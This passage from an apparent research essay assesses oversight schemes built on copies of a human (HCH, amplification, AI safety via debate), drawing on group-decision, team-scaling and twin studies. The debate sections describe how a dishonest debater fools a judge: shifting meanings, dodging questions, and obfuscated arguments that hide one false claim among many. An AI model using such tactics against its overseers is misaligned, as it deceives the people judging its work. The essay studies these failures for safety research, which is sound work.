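Copies can sometimes do better with a different voting rule. In Hugh's example, about 70% of the copies approve a false proof of the misleading kind, while about 80% approve a valid proof of the ordinary kind. If a large group accepts a proof only when at least 75% of its members approve, it will almost never accept a false one. However, it will also reject valid proofs of the misleading kind, which only 30% approve. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows more generally that correlated mistakes can change which threshold is best, and that some error remains however large the committee becomes. Choosing the 75% threshold requires knowing how often Hugh is wrong about each kind of proof. Somebody could learn this by testing him on proofs whose validity they already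 knew, but not by asking the copies to vote again.

### Searching with identical methods

Copies may also have to search for something, such as a proof or the best layout for a bus network. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, simulated searches by teams of simple algorithms and reported that a randomly chosen team did better than a team of the algorithms that performed best individually.

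Their simulation used 2,000 points arranged in a loop. Each point had a value, and solvers tried to find the highest one. Each solver had three different step lengths between 1 and 20. A solver with steps of 12, 4 and 13 that starts at point 500 first checks point 512 and moves there if the value is higher. It then does the same with the point 4 ahead of its current position, then 13 ahead, and then starts again with 12. It stops when none of its three steps leads to a higher value.

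If a solver with steps of 12, 4 and 13 stops at point 500, an identical one that takes over will check points 512, 504 and 513 and also stop at 500. Both are stuck at a local optimum, a point that looks best only because their method doesn't lead to a better one. A solver with steps of 7, 9 and 14 checks points 507, 509 and 514 instead. If it moves to a higher value, the first solver may be able to continue from there. In Hong and Page's simulation, ten random solvers working together did better than the ten best of the 6,840 possible ones. Their explanation was that the best solvers tend to be similar.

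In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson showed that Hong and Page's theorem is false as stated, because it needs the extra condition that no two points have the same value. With that condition added, the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. It assumes that every solver sometimes fails alone, that all of them together always succeed, and that several copies of one solver do no better than a single copy. A large enough random team will almost certainly include every kind of solver, and such a team always succeeds. The "best" team, chosen from a much larger pool, consists entirely of copies of the single best solver, so it sometimes fails. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) makes the same point about these copies.

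Thompson objected that the theorem is useless for choosing staff, since employers can't clone job applicants. This objection is weaker for the proposals here, which do involve cloning. But the theorem can't show that copies add nothing, because it assumes this. Thompson called the assumption "strikingly restrictive and artificial", since it rules out any sensible division of work.

The simulation is also weaker evidence for diversity than it seems. When Thompson repeated it with teams chosen to be as different as possible, those teams did worse than the median random team. A later replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models don't reliably show when. The example of the solver stuck at point 500 doesn't depend on these results, because a second searcher with the same method and starting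 point won't get any further.

Thompson pointed out that ten copies of an algorithm set to paint a house would all paint the same wall, while ten people probably wouldn't. Copies of Hugh fall in between. They are people, so they can divide up a job, but if they all wake at the same moment in identical rooms with identical instructions, they may well all choose the same wall. Giving each copy a number would solve this.

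### Giving copies different starting points, methods and roles

The best reply to these limits is that nobody has to give every copy the same instructions. Suppose that a copy starting from a random point has a one in five chance of finding the best solution. If ten identical copies start from the same point, they all succeed or all fail, so their chance is still 20%. If they start from ten independently chosen points, the chance that at least one succeeds is

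1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89.

This is a large gain, and it doesn't depend on differences between the copies' minds. But someone must recognise the best solution when a copy finds it. The website did this for Project Euler puzzles. Hugh can check each step of a proof, though he may miss some errors. A forecast or a judgement about which transport system would serve a city better is much harder to check.

Copies can also use different methods. One Hugh might try induction while another looks for a counterexample and a third criticizes their work. If nobody can check the answers, this helps only if a new method or role leads Hugh to make different mistakes. *Model Capability Dominates* found that giving copies of a language model different strategies for competition mathematics didn't help, but people may be more flexible.

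*The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2009) tested whether people can improve their own estimates by deliberately taking another view. 101 students in Basel were asked to date 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. Half then simply guessed again. The others had to assume that their first guess was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was probably too high or too low, and make a new guess on that basis.

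Averaging the two guesses reduced the error by 0.3 percentage points for students who simply guessed again and by 4.1 for those who considered the opposite. Averaging a student's first guess with another student's reduced it by 7.1, so a second view from the same person helped a little over half as much as another person's guess. However, 12 of the 50 students who considered the opposite became less accurate. Considering the opposite also made the two guesses more likely to fall on either side of the true date, where their errors partly cancel. This happened for 13.6% of the questions, compared with 7.9% for students who just guessed again and 17.6% for pairs of different students.

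Later work casts doubt on this result. A reanalysis of the same data, *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement*, found that the advantage of the special instructions disappeared under measures unaffected by how often people repeated their first answer. Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski (2024), in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, asked 285 people questions about animals, such as how long a red fox lives. The average of two guesses beat the first guess slightly more than half the time, and considering the opposite didn't reliably raise that rate. They concluded that thinking of two similar animals and estimating from those worked better, but that asking a second person still beat asking oneself twice.

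One step in the instructions, asking people whether their first guess was too high or too low, may do harm. *The Psychology of Second Guesses* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2021) reports nine studies with 8,465 people, some of whom were asked this before they guessed again. The question made people more likely to give a more extreme second guess. Someone who had guessed that 42% of people preferred politics to sports, for instance, might decide that the true figure was even lower. For most questions, this reduced the benefit of averaging the two guesses, and sometimes it made the average worse than the first guess. It helped only when the correct answer was extreme.

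The closest test of giving a copy a different role is in *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions* (Van de Calseyde and Efendić, 2025). The researchers asked people to make their second guess as if they were a friend whose views were very different from their own. In the first two experiments, which had about 2,400 participants and 120 questions, the correlation between first and second guesses fell from about 0.75 to 0.33, which is lower than the 0.5 for casino visitors who waited several weeks between guesses.

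The lower correlation didn't always make the average more accurate. The imagined friend helped on hard questions, where first guesses were far from the truth, but moved good answers in the wrong direction on easy ones. Van de Calseyde and Efendić could tell which questions were hard because they knew the correct answers. Hugh would have to decide when to consult a disagreeing copy without knowing them.

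## Predicting how a team of copies would work together

Hugh can at least start from his own mind when he predicts what one copy would do. He has no such starting point for a thousand copies working together, because nobody has experienced being a thousand people. The copies would form 499,500 pairs, and picturing each pair for one minute would take almost a year without a break.

So he falls back on a theory of organisations, drawn from the offices he has worked in or the economics he has read, and adjusts it for the fact that everybody is Hugh. His answer may feel like something he observed in his imagination, but it depends on whether the theory is right. Wentworth and Shah reached opposite verdicts on a tree of their own copies, and their disagreement was largely about organisations, which are easier to check beliefs about than copies are.

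### How much extra work people expect from a larger team

Staats, Milkman and Fox (2012), in *The team scaling fallacy*, tested whether people can predict how much labour a larger team will use. In their first experiment, 267 business students at UCLA built a human figure from 50 Lego pieces, in randomly assigned teams of two or four. Each team had up to 30 minutes to plan before the clock started, and during that time members could look at the finished model one at a time. If the team's figure contained a mistake, one member could look at the model again and report back.

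In Staats and colleagues' study, pairs took 18 minutes on average and teams of four took 13. Doubling the team cut the time by only a little over a quarter, so the average labour used rose from about 36 person-minutes to about 52. Twenty of the 67 teams hadn't finished after 30 minutes, and the researchers counted them as taking exactly 30, so the true averages were higher.

At the University of Pennsylvania, 178 students saw the instructions and a picture of the model, and each estimated the labour for one size of team. They could earn up to $2 for accuracy, less five cents for every minute of error. In a second experiment, 80 business students in North Carolina estimated the labour for both team sizes before they knew the size of their own team. Every team then finished building a 188-piece set. A separate group of 197 outsiders also estimated the labour for both sizes.

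| | Person-minutes, team of two | Person-minutes, team of four | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pieces: actual | 36.3 | 52.6 | 1.45 |
| 50 pieces: outsiders' estimate | 22.9 | 30.1 | 1.31 |
| 188 pieces: actual | 72.4 | 111.5 | 1.54 |
| 188 pieces: builders' estimate | 34.1 | 42.8 | 1.26 |
| 188 pieces: outsiders' estimate | 50.0 | 47.1 | 0.94 |

Everybody's estimates were too low, which the planning fallacy might explain for the builders. Staats and colleagues were more interested in how the error grew with team size, which they called the team scaling fallacy. The first experiment is fairly weak evidence for it. The estimators did expect larger teams to use more labour, and the growth in their error was only just statistically significant on a one-sided test. The second experiment is stronger evidence. The outsiders expected four people to use about as much labour as two, and 84% of them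 underestimated the ratio between the two amounts, as did 75% of the builders.

After the second experiment, the researchers explained its purpose, and the builders talked animatedly about the large, inefficient teams they had worked in. They already had the relevant experience, but it doesn't seem to have affected their estimates much.

The proposed cause is coordination neglect. People notice that a larger team can divide the work, but forget that someone has to combine the parts. When Staats and colleagues asked the outsiders to explain their estimates, 54% mentioned a benefit of a larger team and 38% mentioned a cost. Those who mentioned a benefit gave ratios about a third lower than those who didn't, after controlling for whether they also mentioned a cost. But they gave these explanations after making their estimates, so some may have been rationalisations.

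This is a particular danger when judging factored cognition. Listing the parts of a job can make people's forecasts less optimistic, but Staats and colleagues warned that it might make coordination neglect worse, because the list leaves out the work of joining the parts. A researcher may picture in detail how Hugh splits a conjecture into lemmas A, B and C, but not think about what happens if the three answers are incompatible.

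Professional forecasters did much better. Staats and colleagues analysed 1,118 projects at a software company, where trained staff estimated the labour before the project team existed. The median project involved 12 people and 5,451 hours of work. The researchers measured optimism as

(actual hours − estimated hours) ÷ estimated hours.

The average was about −4%, so the forecasts were slightly too high. But optimism rose by about 3.5 percentage points for every 18 extra people on a team. Team size may not have caused this rise, because the forecasters didn't know exactly how many people would join, and projects in trouble may have taken on more staff. Counting only the people on the team at a project's midpoint gave similar results, but Staats and colleagues couldn't rule this out.

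The bias was therefore small among people who made such forecasts for a living and got frequent feedback. Someone imagining a thousand copies gets no such feedback and is more like the students.

Extrapolating from four Lego builders to a tree of Hughs would be rash. In a 2022 online discussion of HCH, one commenter offered what they called a "crackpot quantitative model", based on a handful of projects, mostly in programming. In this model, a team's speed grows with the square root of its size, so doubling the team multiplies the total labour needed for a task by √2, or about 1.41. That is close to the Lego results. Ought's 10,101 workers, with 15 minutes each, would work about 100 times as fast as one person, so together they would achieve what one person does in 25 hours. Adding up their time instead gives more than a working year. Neither figure is very reliable for a team that large,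 but the difference shows how much the prediction depends on the imaginer's theory of organisations.

### Which tasks suit a group

Building Lego is only one task, but *The Task Space* describes an experiment with 20, each at three levels of complexity. Its 1,231 participants worked alone, in threes or in sixes. The researchers compared each group with an equal number of people who had done the same task alone. Groups beat a randomly chosen person from this comparison set in 93% of the conditions, but beat the best person in only 26%. Depending on the task, groups ranged from three times worse than the best individual to 60% better.

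For copies, the two comparisons are nearly the same, because the best copy is about as good as the average one. A group of strangers can beat its average member by working out who is best at the task and following them. Copies can't gain anything this way, so the 93% figure is probably too optimistic for them. The 26% figure may be too pessimistic, since a team of copies of a capable person has no weak member to hold it back.

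The best predictor of a group's advantage was whether people could show that an answer was correct. Groups did well at unscrambling words, where everyone recognises the answer once somebody finds it, and badly at moral reasoning. Making words from a set of letters and writing advertisements both call for ideas, but groups had an advantage only in making words, where anyone can check whether a word exists. The groups writing advertisements became absorbed in discussing whether their drafts were appealing.

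Hugh's proof therefore suits a team of copies better than the comparison of two transport systems does. Because copies have the same tastes, they might agree on a transport system faster than strangers would, but quick agreement wouldn't show that they had chosen the better one.

As the tasks became more complex, groups' advantage over an average individual grew when they assigned students to rooms but shrank when they played Whac-a-Mole. So it isn't safe to assume that teams that succeed at one kind of work will succeed at another.

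### Losses that copies would avoid and losses they would keep

In 1972 the psychologist Ivan Steiner summed up the performance of groups in an equation:

actual output = potential output − process loss.

Process loss is the gap between what a group's members could achieve together and what they do achieve. If the four-person teams in the first Lego experiment had used no more total labour than the pairs, they would have finished in about 9 minutes. They took 13, so they lost at least 4 minutes, and probably more, since pairs have to coordinate too.

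Some of this loss occurs because people try less hard when others are working too. The rest comes from poor coordination, when people try hard but duplicate work, wait for each other or misunderstand a message. Bibb Latané and colleagues separated the two in 1979 by asking people to shout as loudly as they could. People who wrongly believed that five others were shouting with them made about three quarters as much noise as they did alone. When six people actually shouted together, the noise per person fell to little more than a third of the solo level. Coordination caused the additional loss, because people shouted at slightly different moments and their sound waves partly cancelled out.

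Copies who all want the same result would have less reason to leave the work to others. But people don't always loaf out of self-interest. If Hugh reads a proof less carefully when he knows that nine other people are checking it, every copy of Hugh will do the same. The thought experiment usually stipulates that the copies are well motivated, but a faithful copy may not be.

Removing selfish motives might also help a team less than it seems. In *Under (peer) pressure*, Chadi and Homolka (2023) paid German students to download and label journal articles in teams of two or three. Each correct article earned the team ten cents, shared equally, so a student kept five cents per correct article in a pair but just over three in a team of three. Despite the weaker incentive in the larger teams, average output per person was almost the same. Students in those teams did slack off when their partners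 had poor computer skills, but skilled partners seemed to make them work harder. The students worked for only 20 minutes, and the experiment can't show what would happen in a much larger team.

Coordination losses would largely remain, because they don't depend on anyone's motives. *How do humans overcome individual computational limitations by working together?* proposes thinking of each mind as one node in a distributed computing system. The computers in such a system may be identical and have no motives at all, yet adding more of them eventually stops helping. If a share s of the job has to happen in sequence, n computers can speed it up by a factor of at most

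1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/n).

If 5% of a task must be done in sequence, a thousand computers are less than 20 times as fast as one. A thousand copies of Hugh would face the same limit, and they would also lose time writing and reading messages.

HCH limits the number of messages because copies in different branches can't talk to each other. Ought's 10,101 workers could form about 51 million pairs, but their tree has only 10,100 links.

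An engineer in the 2022 discussion explained why that could be a drawback. On the ten-person teams he had worked in, people constantly explained things to each other, until they all understood much of the same material. He sometimes checked laser specifications, sketched algorithms and questioned the customer's requirements on the same project. He wasn't the best person for each of these jobs, but it helped that he knew about all of them, because the best solution to a laser problem was sometimes to change the algorithm. He thought such a project would collapse if the ten people were replaced with 100, each working a tenth of the time. In a tree, the Hugh working on the laser problem might never learn that the project had an algorithm he could suggest changing.

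### Whether shared goals would be enough

That discussion began with an essay by Wentworth, which he called an uncharitable rant and didn't fully endorse on reflection. He argued that selfish staff can't be the whole reason real organisations split up their work so badly, since most bureaucrats are decent people trying to help.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about alignment, replied that Wentworth was relying too heavily on human institutions. Real people have different interests, and they are expensive, so organisations have to economise on them. Copies would have neither problem. Wei Dai had studied economic theories of why large firms exist instead of everyone working as an independent contractor, and he thought these theories all assumed that people have different interests. Without that assumption, most of the inefficiencies in the models would disappear. He was sceptical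 of HCH overall, but he wanted to know why shared goals and unlimited free labour still wouldn't be enough.

Wentworth had read some of the same research but drew a different lesson. He thought a major limit on organisations was credit assignment, or working out which contributions helped and which did harm. Suppose a four-level tree of 1,111 Hughs produces a proof that turns out to be wrong. No Hugh wants to hide his mistake, but somebody still has to find it. Wentworth argued that prices help with this sort of problem even among people who share a single goal, because prices carry information about what things cost.

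Another participant supported him with an example from a shared house. Early in the Covid pandemic, the housemates spent hours each week negotiating what everyone could do. They then switched to a tax. Each person could do as they liked, but had to estimate their risk of infection and pay the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. Even though the housemates trusted each other to report honestly, the tax saved them a lot of negotiation. His colleagues at work similarly asked people to name a price for staying late or moving desks. Sometimes the price was surprisingly high, which revealed a drawback that the participant hadn't thought of.

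Copies would have the same difficulty, because one Hugh may not know that another is two minutes from finishing a proof and would lose his train of thought if interrupted. Wei Dai accepted that prices can carry such information, but replied that detailed work isn't necessarily a problem when labour is free. Another commenter suggested that a tree of copies could devote 90% or 99% of its work to supervision and coordination, which no human organisation could afford. Wentworth answered that the tree would have to work out how to do this itself, which he thought was about as hard as the alignment problem.

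Economists have studied organisations whose members share goals, although Wentworth suspected that they had neglected prices in such groups. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner's *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972) models groups whose members all want the same thing but have different information, and for whom communication is costly. In 2000, Luis Garicano showed that similar assumptions can produce a hierarchy in which most workers handle common problems and pass rare ones up to specialists. Wei Dai was therefore wrong that inefficiency in these models always requires conflicting interests. These results don't establish how large the losses would be in a tree of copies.

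Wentworth based his prediction on his experience at several start-ups of about 20 people. His coworkers seemed to share a goal and weren't fighting over credit, yet the companies had "no shortage" of coordination problems. This is relevant evidence, but it comes from one person's memory of a few small companies. Their employees also differed in skill and background, so some of the problems may have come from differences that copies wouldn't have.

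His other argument concerned messages that spread because they are catchy. A copy far down the tree might ignore its question and report that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If the message is gripping enough, the next copy passes it on whether or not it is true, and this can happen even if every copy in the chain is honest.

Some arithmetic shows what this depends on. The bottom level of Christiano's ten-level tree has a billion people. If one in a million of them writes a message like this, there are a thousand such messages, and each must get past eight readers to reach the top. If every reader independently passes it on half the time, about four arrive:

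1,000 × 0.5^8 ≈ 4.

If readers pass it on only 30% of the time, the average falls to 0.07. But an argument that fools one Hugh will probably fool the next, so a message that gets past the first reader may go all the way up. A tree of different people might be safer in this case. Wentworth thought copies of himself would watch for such messages, though he wasn't confident that this would protect them.

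Shah agreed with Wei Dai that shared goals would help, and added that copies are easier to train. Teaching a thousand employees a set of working rules for 20 hours each takes 20,000 hours, or about ten working years, while teaching Hugh before copying him takes only 20 hours. Developers could therefore teach much more elaborate rules in the same total time. Wentworth accepted this point, but said that if the hope for HCH depended on it, researchers ought to make it central to their proposals and test it on people.

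Shah thought that a group as large as repeated amplification could approximate would have strategies that no human organisation could use. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that anyone could defend any plan by supposing that things change at a large enough scale. Shah conceded that his argument works only if a larger group does at least slightly better than a smaller one at each step. He also thought large organisations suffer from rules that the outside world imposes on them, which might not apply to a group of copies.

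### Evidence from twins and from teams with one goal

Identical twins are the closest humans come to copies, and psychologists have watched them work together. Researchers give pairs of twins a joint task and compare identical pairs with fraternal ones, who also share a home and a birthday but share fewer of their genes. Observatory's *The Science of Twins and the Human Fascination With Them* calls this design "twins as couples".

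The psychologist Nancy Segal has run several such studies. In one, described in *Meeting one's twin*, identical twins cooperated more on a joint puzzle than fraternal twins and completed it more successfully, although all the children could do puzzles competently alone. In *Cooperation and competition between twins*, Segal and Hershberger (1999) had twins play a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Identical twins again cooperated more than fraternal twins. In *Cooperation and competition as a function of zygosity*, Loh and Elliott (1998) studied 31 identical and 24 fraternal pairs of children in Singapore and found that the two groups responded differently to payoffs that rewarded different forms of cooperation.

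These results partly support the idea that similar people have less conflict. But the Prisoner's Dilemma shows that identical people can have competing interests, since each twin scores points separately. If Hugh would like somebody else to do the tedious checking, so would all his copies.

Identical twins are also better at coordinating without talking. *Tacit coordination in monozygotic twins, dizygotic twins and virtual twins* tested 53 identical pairs, 85 fraternal pairs and 42 pairs of unrelated siblings of the same age, all between 7 and 13. The children answered questions alone, then tried to give the same answers as their sibling. Identical twins agreed most often. *Twin Study of Tacit Coordination* (Niculae, Segal and Marelich, 2020) reported a similar advantage over fraternal twins on requests such as naming a book. *Meeting of minds* (McGuire, Marelich and colleagues, 2014) suggests,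 from the earlier result with children, that identical twins may reach agreement without negotiating partly because they behave alike.

This skill could let copies send fewer messages. Two Hughs would probably choose the same notation, or look for a missing file in the same place. But it helps only when they need to make the same choice, and it could hinder them when they have to divide up a job.

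Twins don't always do their best work together either. *Meeting one's twin* also describes a 1934 experiment in which identical twins performed more alike when they worked side by side than when they worked apart. When one twin was much more skilled, that twin let the other catch up, which suggests that the better worker was holding back.

Teams with a single goal provide another comparison. In *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure* (2003), Roberto Weber and Colin Camerer paired students and showed both members of each pair the same photographs of offices. One student described certain pictures for the other to pick out, and both earned more for working quickly. With practice, the pairs invented short names for the pictures and became much faster. Weber and Camerer then merged pairs with different names for the pictures. Performance fell, although nobody gained from failure. The participants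 had expected the merged teams to do better than they did.

This supports Wentworth's view that people can waste effort even when their interests don't conflict. It also supports Shah's point about training, because copies made after the practice rounds would all know the same names. But they would lose that advantage on a problem that needed new names, because copies in separate branches would each have to invent their own.

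The twin studies are much weaker evidence about large groups. Most of them tested children on games and short puzzles, and identical twins have had years to get used to each other, unlike new copies. A pair of twins also has only one working relationship to manage, so these studies can't show how much more effort coordination takes as a team grows, which is what the students forecasting the Lego teams misjudged.

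## Imagining an honest copy arguing against a dishonest one

Every copy of Hugh in HCH is trying to find the right answer, but in debate one copy may be trying to hide it. Suppose one Hugh must defend a false lemma to a judge who knows little mathematics, and a second Hugh must expose the error. The second Hugh has the same training and knows the same tricks, so he ought to notice whatever the first is hiding. He also seems to have the easier job, because he needs to find only one flaw, while the first Hugh has to keep the whole argument consistent.

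### What the intuition and the theorem assume

Irving and colleagues based their proposal on the expectation that refuting a lie is easier than sustaining one. The proposal assumes that the honest debater can find a flaw in the liar's argument and explain it to the judge in a few words, and that the judge will then rule against the liar because of that one flaw, even if the liar's other points sounded good. Irving and colleagues suspected that people might find judging this way unnatural and go on believing whichever point had moved them most. They also worried that judges might reject any argument that contradicted what they already believed.

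Irving and colleagues had some experience to draw on as well as imagination. They built a website where two people argue about whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog, in front of a judge who can't see it. Each player can reveal one pixel. In their example, the honest player says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. The liar replies that the animal is a dog and the green is a blade of grass. The honest player points out that grass would also show at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Eventually they disagree about a single pixel, and the honest player reveals it. Irving and colleagues played this game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie once the players had learned to play well.

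"AI safety via debate" also reports an experiment without people. The judge was a program trained to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. Two software players then took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The true digit won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name the false digit at the start, but only 74.4% when the liar could change its claim during the game. In both games the players could see the whole picture, and neither could lie about a pixel shown to the judge.

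According to the theorem in the same paper, debate between ideal players can settle any question in PSPACE. For example, suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below 2^30, about a billion. She must also say how many are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too. Bob points out a wrong half, and Alice has to split it the same way. After 30 rounds only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

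Bob can point to the wrong half only if he knows the right count, so the theorem puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. It also assumes that the judge follows a fixed procedure without mistakes and that every statement has one exact meaning. None of these conditions holds when two copies of Hugh argue in English before a tired judge.

### OpenAI's tests with physics puzzles

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people in every role. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes how the team changed the rules as debates went wrong.

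At first, the debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, and online workers read the transcripts and chose a winner. The workers rushed, so the team switched to better judges who could question the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even with very smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them.

Barnes and colleagues settled on puzzles from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that require a good grasp of physics but little calculation. One asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. Two debaters who understood the problem well argued for different answers, one of them honestly. A non-expert judge had at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time, because a small statistical improvement wouldn't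 show that honesty had a clear, systematic advantage.

The free-form debates failed because the liar could avoid the weak part of the argument. In one debate about ice, the honest player asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had an uneven density. The liar pretended not to understand and asked a new question. Judges lost track of which questions the debaters had answered. A liar who chose how to break down the problem could also make a series of true statements that led to a false conclusion. The honest player then spent the debate attacking that breakdown instead of presenting a better one.

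The first repair made the debaters focus on smaller and smaller disagreements. Each debater supports their answer with two to four short claims, objects to the other's claims, and concedes or challenges each objection to their own. One of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round, and the judge decides the whole debate based on the last round.

Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a liar who says there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The next round is about the liar's claim that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. The round after that is about the number of primes between 5 and 10.

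This last question shows why the repair wasn't enough. The liar can argue that there are three primes up to 5 and two between 5 and 10, which makes five. The second claim is true only if "between" includes 5, since 7 is the only other prime in that range, but then the argument counts 5 twice. The liar can switch meanings depending on which part the honest player attacks. In the physics debates, the same thing happened with phrases such as "the displacement of the iceberg", which might or might not include the trapped air. Explaining the difference in 250 characters was hard, and honest players also used ambiguous phrases.

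### Cross-examining a copy

The second repair uses copies directly. When a debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of that debater at that moment. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know how the debate has gone since then, so it can't choose the most convenient meaning. If the honest player asks whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5, the copy has to answer, and the honest player then attacks whichever part of the argument that answer makes false. If several copies give different answers, the honest player can show the judge the contradiction.

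In theory, this extends the class of questions that ideal debaters can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions may take exponentially long to write down or check. The proof assumes that the two debaters are copies of each other, so each knows how the other would answer.

Nobody can save a copy of a human debater, so Barnes and colleagues proposed using teams of two. One member of each team leaves the room while the others debate. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed his meaning, Bob's partner comes back, reads the debate only up to the original statement, and answers the same question as Bob. Alice's partner sees both answers and guesses which one came from Bob's partner. A correct guess wins the debate for Alice's team. Barnes and colleagues hadn't yet tested these rules. Barnes and Christiano later described a simpler version in which the teammate just answers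 the questions, which encourages debaters to write clear notes about what they mean.

A teammate is a poor substitute for a copy, since two honest people may describe the same idea differently. Real copies would create a stranger problem, which Barnes and colleagues illustrated with a game of rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies and teammates lose unless they make the same move. Any reasoning that lets a player predict their partner also lets their opponents predict them both. A debater under cross-examination similarly wants their copies to answer consistently without the opponent being able to exploit them. Barnes and colleagues suspected that this game has no stable solution, and that training AI systems to play it might produce strange behaviour.

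### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Elizabeth Barnes came about as close as a person can to arguing against her own copy when she played both sides of a debate about how far water would squirt from two pipes. As the honest debater, she was confident that the distances would be equal without friction, since otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. As the liar, she used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. She was pretty sure this argument was wrong, but she couldn't find the mistake, even though the honest side knew everything the dishonest side knew.

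Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, called this the obfuscated argument problem. An obfuscated argument is a long argument with a fatal error that neither debater can locate. Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. The honest debater says that it has smaller prime factors, because a reliable test shows that it isn't prime. The test doesn't find the factors. The liar chooses a number X and claims that there is no such factor below X and none above it. Both debaters know that one of these claims must be false, but if the honest debater could always tell which one, they could use that ability to factor the number.

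The liar can divide each range again and again. Suppose this produces N claims, exactly one of them false, and neither debater has any idea which. If the judge can check k of them, the chance of finding the false one is

k/N.

If one of 1,000 claims is false, ten checks have a 1% chance of finding it. Finding ten true claims is therefore almost no evidence that the argument is sound. A judge who initially thought it equally likely to be sound or obfuscated would raise the probability that it was sound only from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.99), or about 50.3%. Checking works better if an argument can fail only by containing many errors. If 100 of the 1,000 claims were false, ten checks would find at least one of them about 65% of the time.

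Structured debate doesn't avoid this problem, because it follows only one path through the argument. If every claim splits into two, ten rounds lead to one of 1,024 final claims. An honest debater who knows where the error is can lead the debate to it, but one who has to guess at every split has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect the factoring example to fool anybody. The honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than testing for primes, so failing to find a factor proves little. The physics arguments were more worrying because they looked like honest ones. To build one, the liar chooses a related claim A that is about 50% likely to be true if the liar's answer F is false. The liar then asserts both A and "if A, then F". When F is false, exactly one of these assertions is false, but neither debater knows which. By repeating this step,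 the liar can spread the doubt over as many claims as they like.

An honest argument can also be long and depend on every step. Barnes and Christiano drew two honest argument trees for their physics questions, and each had about 30 claims before it was half complete. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the final claims, which the two researchers thought was probably unreasonable. An expert may know the answer from experience without being able to write a short proof that a layperson can follow.

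They had hoped that debaters could use their expertise to show that an enormous argument was sound by examining only a few parts of it. They now considered this hope "overly optimistic". They wrote that if the honest debater has limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater could have verified in full. The problem may also limit iterated amplification, because Hugh can honestly split a question into subquestions that no copy of him can answer.

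Irving and others had warned years earlier that the best play in a debate might be too hard to compute, so careful thought had revealed this weakness, but not how easily people could exploit it in ordinary language. The tests don't show how often people would succeed. The team had given up large statistical comparisons to improve its rules quickly, and when a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the hidden errors, the reply was "not systematically".

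### Later experiments with human and AI judges

Most later experiments gave the judge an easier way to check the debaters. Parrish and colleagues (2022) asked judges difficult questions about long passages they couldn't read in full. One or two short rounds of argument for opposing answers didn't make the judges significantly more accurate.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023), human debaters who had read a whole story argued in front of judges who hadn't. The debaters could quote the story, and software checked their quotations against the text. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters in a similar set-up. In both experiments, debate clearly helped the human judges. *Training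 Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that AI judges also became more accurate when the debaters had trained by arguing against each other.

A checked quotation works much like a revealed pixel, because it gives the judge a fact that the liar can't deny. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, but they consistently did better with debate than alone only when the debaters had read a text that the judges hadn't. Results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics, where everyone saw the same question. An obfuscated argument is more likely to succeed on these tasks, because no quotation can show who is right.

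In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate without a hidden text. The topics were scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic passenger flight. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements, with three turns each and at most 100 words per turn. The researchers chose the human judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic.

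| Human judges in | What the debaters had that the judges lacked | Comparison | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues (2023) | The whole story | 74% with a single adviser | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues (2024) | The whole story | 60% without help | 88% |
| Carro and colleagues | More knowledge of the topic | 41% before the debate | 58% |

The studies made different comparisons, so their gains can't be compared directly, but none of these results reaches the 90% that Barnes and colleagues wanted. Judges in the experiment by Carro and colleagues chose between two statements, so 58% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51% to 49%. A confidence-weighted vote among several people raised accuracy to 65%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern when people with mainstream or sceptical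 views judged claims about COVID-19. Debate improved their accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser slightly reduced it.

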